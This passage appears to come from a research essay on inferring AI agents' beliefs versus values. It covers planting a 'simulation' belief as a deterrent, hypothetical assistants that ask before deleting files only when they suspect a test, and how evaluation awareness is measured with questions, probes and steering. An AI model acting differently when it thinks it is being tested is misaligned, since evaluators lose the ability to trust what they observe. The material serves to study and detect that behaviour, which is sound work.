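The critics seem to be right about behaviour, except in the technical case where an agent becomes completely certain of Z. Then q is zero and the disbelieving agent has no worlds left, so its calculation requires dividing by zero, while the indifferent agent values all its actions equally. Agents that can never completely rule out a faulty sensor won't become that certain.

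The two methods also differ in how easily designers can undo them. If they remove the constant from the indifferent agent's reward, they immediately have an agent with accurate beliefs about Z. No amount of evidence can correct a prior of zero, so they would have to replace the other agent's prior and work out again what it should conclude from everything it has seen.

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, recommends teaching AI systems to believe that reality is a simulation whose purpose is to train humanity. In such a simulation, an AI that harms people makes it more likely that the owner will switch everything off, including the AI. Habdank presents this as a hypothesis to test, not as a claim about reality.

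The deterrent depends on how likely the AI thinks the story is and how much it wants to survive. If it gives the story a 1 per cent chance and would lose 1,000 points by being switched off for harming someone, its expected loss from causing harm is 10 points. A designer who could set the AI's values directly could get the same initial effect by subtracting 10 points for harming someone. But if the AI then saw evidence ten times as likely if the story were false, the first deterrent would fall to about 1 point, while the second would stay at 10. To match the belief, the designer would have to apply a 1,000-point penalty only in worlds where the story is true, and the expected penalty would then shrink in the same way.

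### A test or the real thing

Now suppose someone else has built the AI, and observers want to know what it believes. The AI is an assistant tidying a computer, and it can either ask a person before deleting some old files or delete them at once. Asking is better for its goals in a test, but deleting at once is better in deployment, when people are really using the assistant, because it saves time.

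One such assistant thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being in a test, but has eight times as much at stake there as in deployment. Another thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being in a test, and has equal stakes in testing and deployment.

| | Chance of a test | Gain from asking in a test | Gain from deleting in deployment | Expected advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 1/5 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 |
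| Second assistant | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 |

Both assistants ask before deleting, and they respond alike to new evidence. Suppose the files contain obviously invented names, which are three times as likely in a test as in deployment. The first assistant's odds on a test go from 1:4 to 3:4, and weighting by its stakes makes them effectively 6:1. The second assistant's odds go from 2:1 to 6:1. Both will start deleting without asking once the evidence favours deployment by more than 2 to 1. By the earlier proof about conditioning, no sequence of hints will make them act differently if they agree on how strongly each hint favours a test or deployment.

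Observers who mistake one assistant for the other may still be surprised. Suppose they see an assistant asking, assume that it overestimates the chance of a test, and convince it that only 20 per cent of its sessions are tests. The second assistant will start deleting files, because the expected advantage of asking falls to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The first assistant will carry on asking, because it already believed the 20 per cent figure.

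A commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* wrote that "every policy is consistent with every belief-state given convoluted enough rewards/values". The commenter concluded that we need strong prior assumptions or extra information to make sense of an agent, or even to recognise one.

Observers could infer the assistant's odds on a test from its choices if they knew its goals. If they know that it has equal stakes in both situations, its choices show that its odds are 2:1. They could try to create equal stakes by offering a point for correctly guessing whether it is in a test. If a point is worth the same to the assistants in both situations, the first guesses "deployment" and the second guesses "test". But the first assistant may also value a point eight times as much in a test. It then scores "test" at 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and "deployment" at 0.8, and gives the same answer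 as the second. The theorist who offered Mr Smith dollars had the same difficulty.

Letting the assistants influence the odds could also help observers tell them apart, as it did with the archer. Suppose each assistant can affect whether its next session is a test or deployment, and receives some computing time either way. The first assistant values an hour eight times as much in a test as in deployment, and the second values it equally in both. Observers start with amounts that leave the assistant indifferent between the two, add one hour to the test amount, and see how many hours they must add to the deployment amount to make it indifferent again. The first assistant needs eight hours and the second needs one. Any other reason to prefer tests or deployment stays the same throughout, so it doesn't affect the result.

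Without such information, predictions about new situations have limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. They assume that a world model (an internal model of how the environment works) guides the agent's behaviour, and they describe the bounds as a theoretical limit on predicting such agents from behavioural data alone. The two assistants illustrate why one should expect a limit, since their records from the old job are identical, but in a new job where tests and deployment matter equally to both, the first will act on its 20 per cent and the second on its two thirds.

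### Recovering beliefs when the goals are known

Beliefs are easier to recover from an agent that accepts many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares three problems. Planning is working out how to act from a known environment and goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is working out an agent's goal from a known environment and policy. The third problem, which the paper studies, is working out the environment from a known goal and policy. Observers of the two assistants know only the policy, so they can't work out the environment this way.

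The environment has finitely many states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Its goals have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and sometimes offer a choice between two sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

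The method uses choices between two ways of succeeding. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to know whether a robot has learned this. The observer tells the robot to pull the lever ten times and lets it aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot has to choose by its first action. The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

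Longer goals give a more precise answer. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If a transition has a probability of 0.3 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps, and about 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it can meet some fixed standard on long enough goals. But the errors for very rare transitions can still be large relative to their probabilities.

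Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more capable, and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

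The method doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at reaching goals in a single step, its policy places no useful bounds on the probabilities in its environment.

This is strong evidence that capable agents must learn how their environments work, but the method separates belief from weight only because it assumes the goals are known. The lever choice is a version of Savage's bet on the two eggs, with the same prize for either option. Suppose the robot secretly values success twice as much when the door opens often. When k is 3, it prefers a 35 per cent chance of a success worth double to a 65 per cent chance of an ordinary one, because twice 0.35 is 0.70, which is greater than 0.65. It switches only at k = 4, as an ordinary robot would if the door opened 40 per cent of the time.

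The theorem excludes this robot because, at k = 3, the robot succeeds only 54 per cent as often as it could. But an observer would already have to know how often the door opens to notice this. Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that recovers the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. This version requires the agent's policy to be nearly optimal according to its own world model. That requirement is weaker than Savage's axioms, but it assumes that the agent has a world model, and the theorem still takes the goals as given.

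The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the theorem has a weaker error bound and requires δ to be below one half. The lever example shows why some such condition is needed. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" always has a 50 per cent chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance, but its choices contain no information about the door. Cifuentes also shows that a general agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

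Allowing hidden states matters for the two assistants because whether a session is a test is hidden from them. But the probability of what happens after an action is different from the probability that the session is a test. An agent could know exactly how tests and deployment each work and still assign any prior probability to being in a test. Richens and colleagues also claim only that the agent's policy contains a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they draw no conclusions about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

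### Asking, probing and steering a language model

Both assistants so far have had probabilities and utilities for observers to find. A language model, which is trained to predict text and then to be useful, may not have either in the sense the theorems require. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, discusses an argument that sufficiently advanced systems probably will have both. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility might accept a series of trades in which it is certain to lose something it values, and a competent system probably wouldn't let that happen. The argument is about future systems and doesn't imply much about present ones. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that current agents don't satisfy the axioms of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage.

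If a model asks before deleting files when an instruction is worded one way, but deletes them without asking when an equivalent instruction is worded differently, there may be no single pair of prior and utility function that fits its choices. In that case, the exchange formula cannot be applied. The model may still contain information about whether it is being tested. Developers want to know whether it does, because a model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere. Habdank's case for planting a belief rests on reports of models that appear to do this.

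Such a difference in behaviour is evidence that the model can tell the situations apart. A fixed weight on tests can't explain it alone, because the weight is the same in both conversations. Something in the conversations must have changed the model's odds, or whatever it has in place of odds. But the model's starting odds can't be inferred from the difference, because both assistants ask when they see invented names and delete when they see strong enough signs of real use.

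The simplest way to measure this recognition, often called evaluation awareness, is to show a model transcripts and ask how likely each is to come from a test. The model's score is how often it gives a higher probability to a random test than to a random real conversation. This score measures recognition well, but it can't distinguish the two assistants. The table shows their probabilities for three transcripts.

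| How strongly the transcript favours a test | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (against) | 6% | 33% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 89% |

The second assistant's odds are always eight times the first's, so they put any set of transcripts in the same order and get the same score, but their calibration differs. If a fifth of all sessions are tests, then half of the transcripts like the last one come from tests, as the first assistant expects. Calibration has to be compared on the mix of sessions that the models actually encounter, because in a study where half of the transcripts are tests, the right answers would be 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and both assistants would look miscalibrated.

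A question also works only if the model's reasons for answering don't contain the weight. Suppose the first assistant is in a session that may itself be a test, and tries to make its stated probability r as accurate as possible by minimising squared error, but cares eight times as much about errors in tests. It then minimises

0.2 × 8 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²,

and the best answer is r = 1.6/2.4, or two thirds. So the first assistant honestly pursues its own goals and reports the second assistant's belief. The same thing can happen to Armstrong's indifferent AI. One of his critics noted that it would tend to answer "yes" when asked whether the event it cares about will happen.

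Researchers can avoid relying on the model's answers by looking at its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the input comes from a test. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about whether the input is from a test, but that information needn't be a degree of belief. Richens and colleagues point out that with methods like this, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both together.

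A better experiment would vary evidence and stakes separately. Researchers could add signs of a test, such as invented names, without changing the stakes, and then change the stakes without adding signs of a test. A quantity in the activations that changes only with the evidence looks like a belief, while one that changes with both may be the product of belief and value. A model might store only that product, and then a probe would have no separate belief to find.

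Researchers can also change a model's activations and watch what it does, a method called steering. If strengthening a pattern associated with tests makes the assistant ask before deleting, the pattern plays some part in its decisions. But raising the assistant's odds that it is being tested eightfold has the same effect on that decision as raising the stakes in tests eightfold, so researchers can't tell from the decision alone which one they changed.

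Observers could use the assistant's predictions to tell whether steering has changed its beliefs or only the stakes. Suppose the next file will contain invented names 90 per cent of the time in a test and 10 per cent of the time in deployment. If the assistant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in a test, it expects invented names with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. If steering raises its odds on a test eightfold, this probability rises to 63 per cent. If steering raises only the stakes, the probability stays at 26 per cent, even though the assistant's decisions about deleting files change in exactly the same way.

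Language models are unusually convenient for this experiment because they assign a probability to every possible next word, and researchers can read those probabilities without offering the model anything in return. But a model may use different probabilities to choose an action than to continue a text. Training a model to be useful can also shift its word probabilities towards words that people like, so these probabilities may mix the model's predictions with what its training rewarded.
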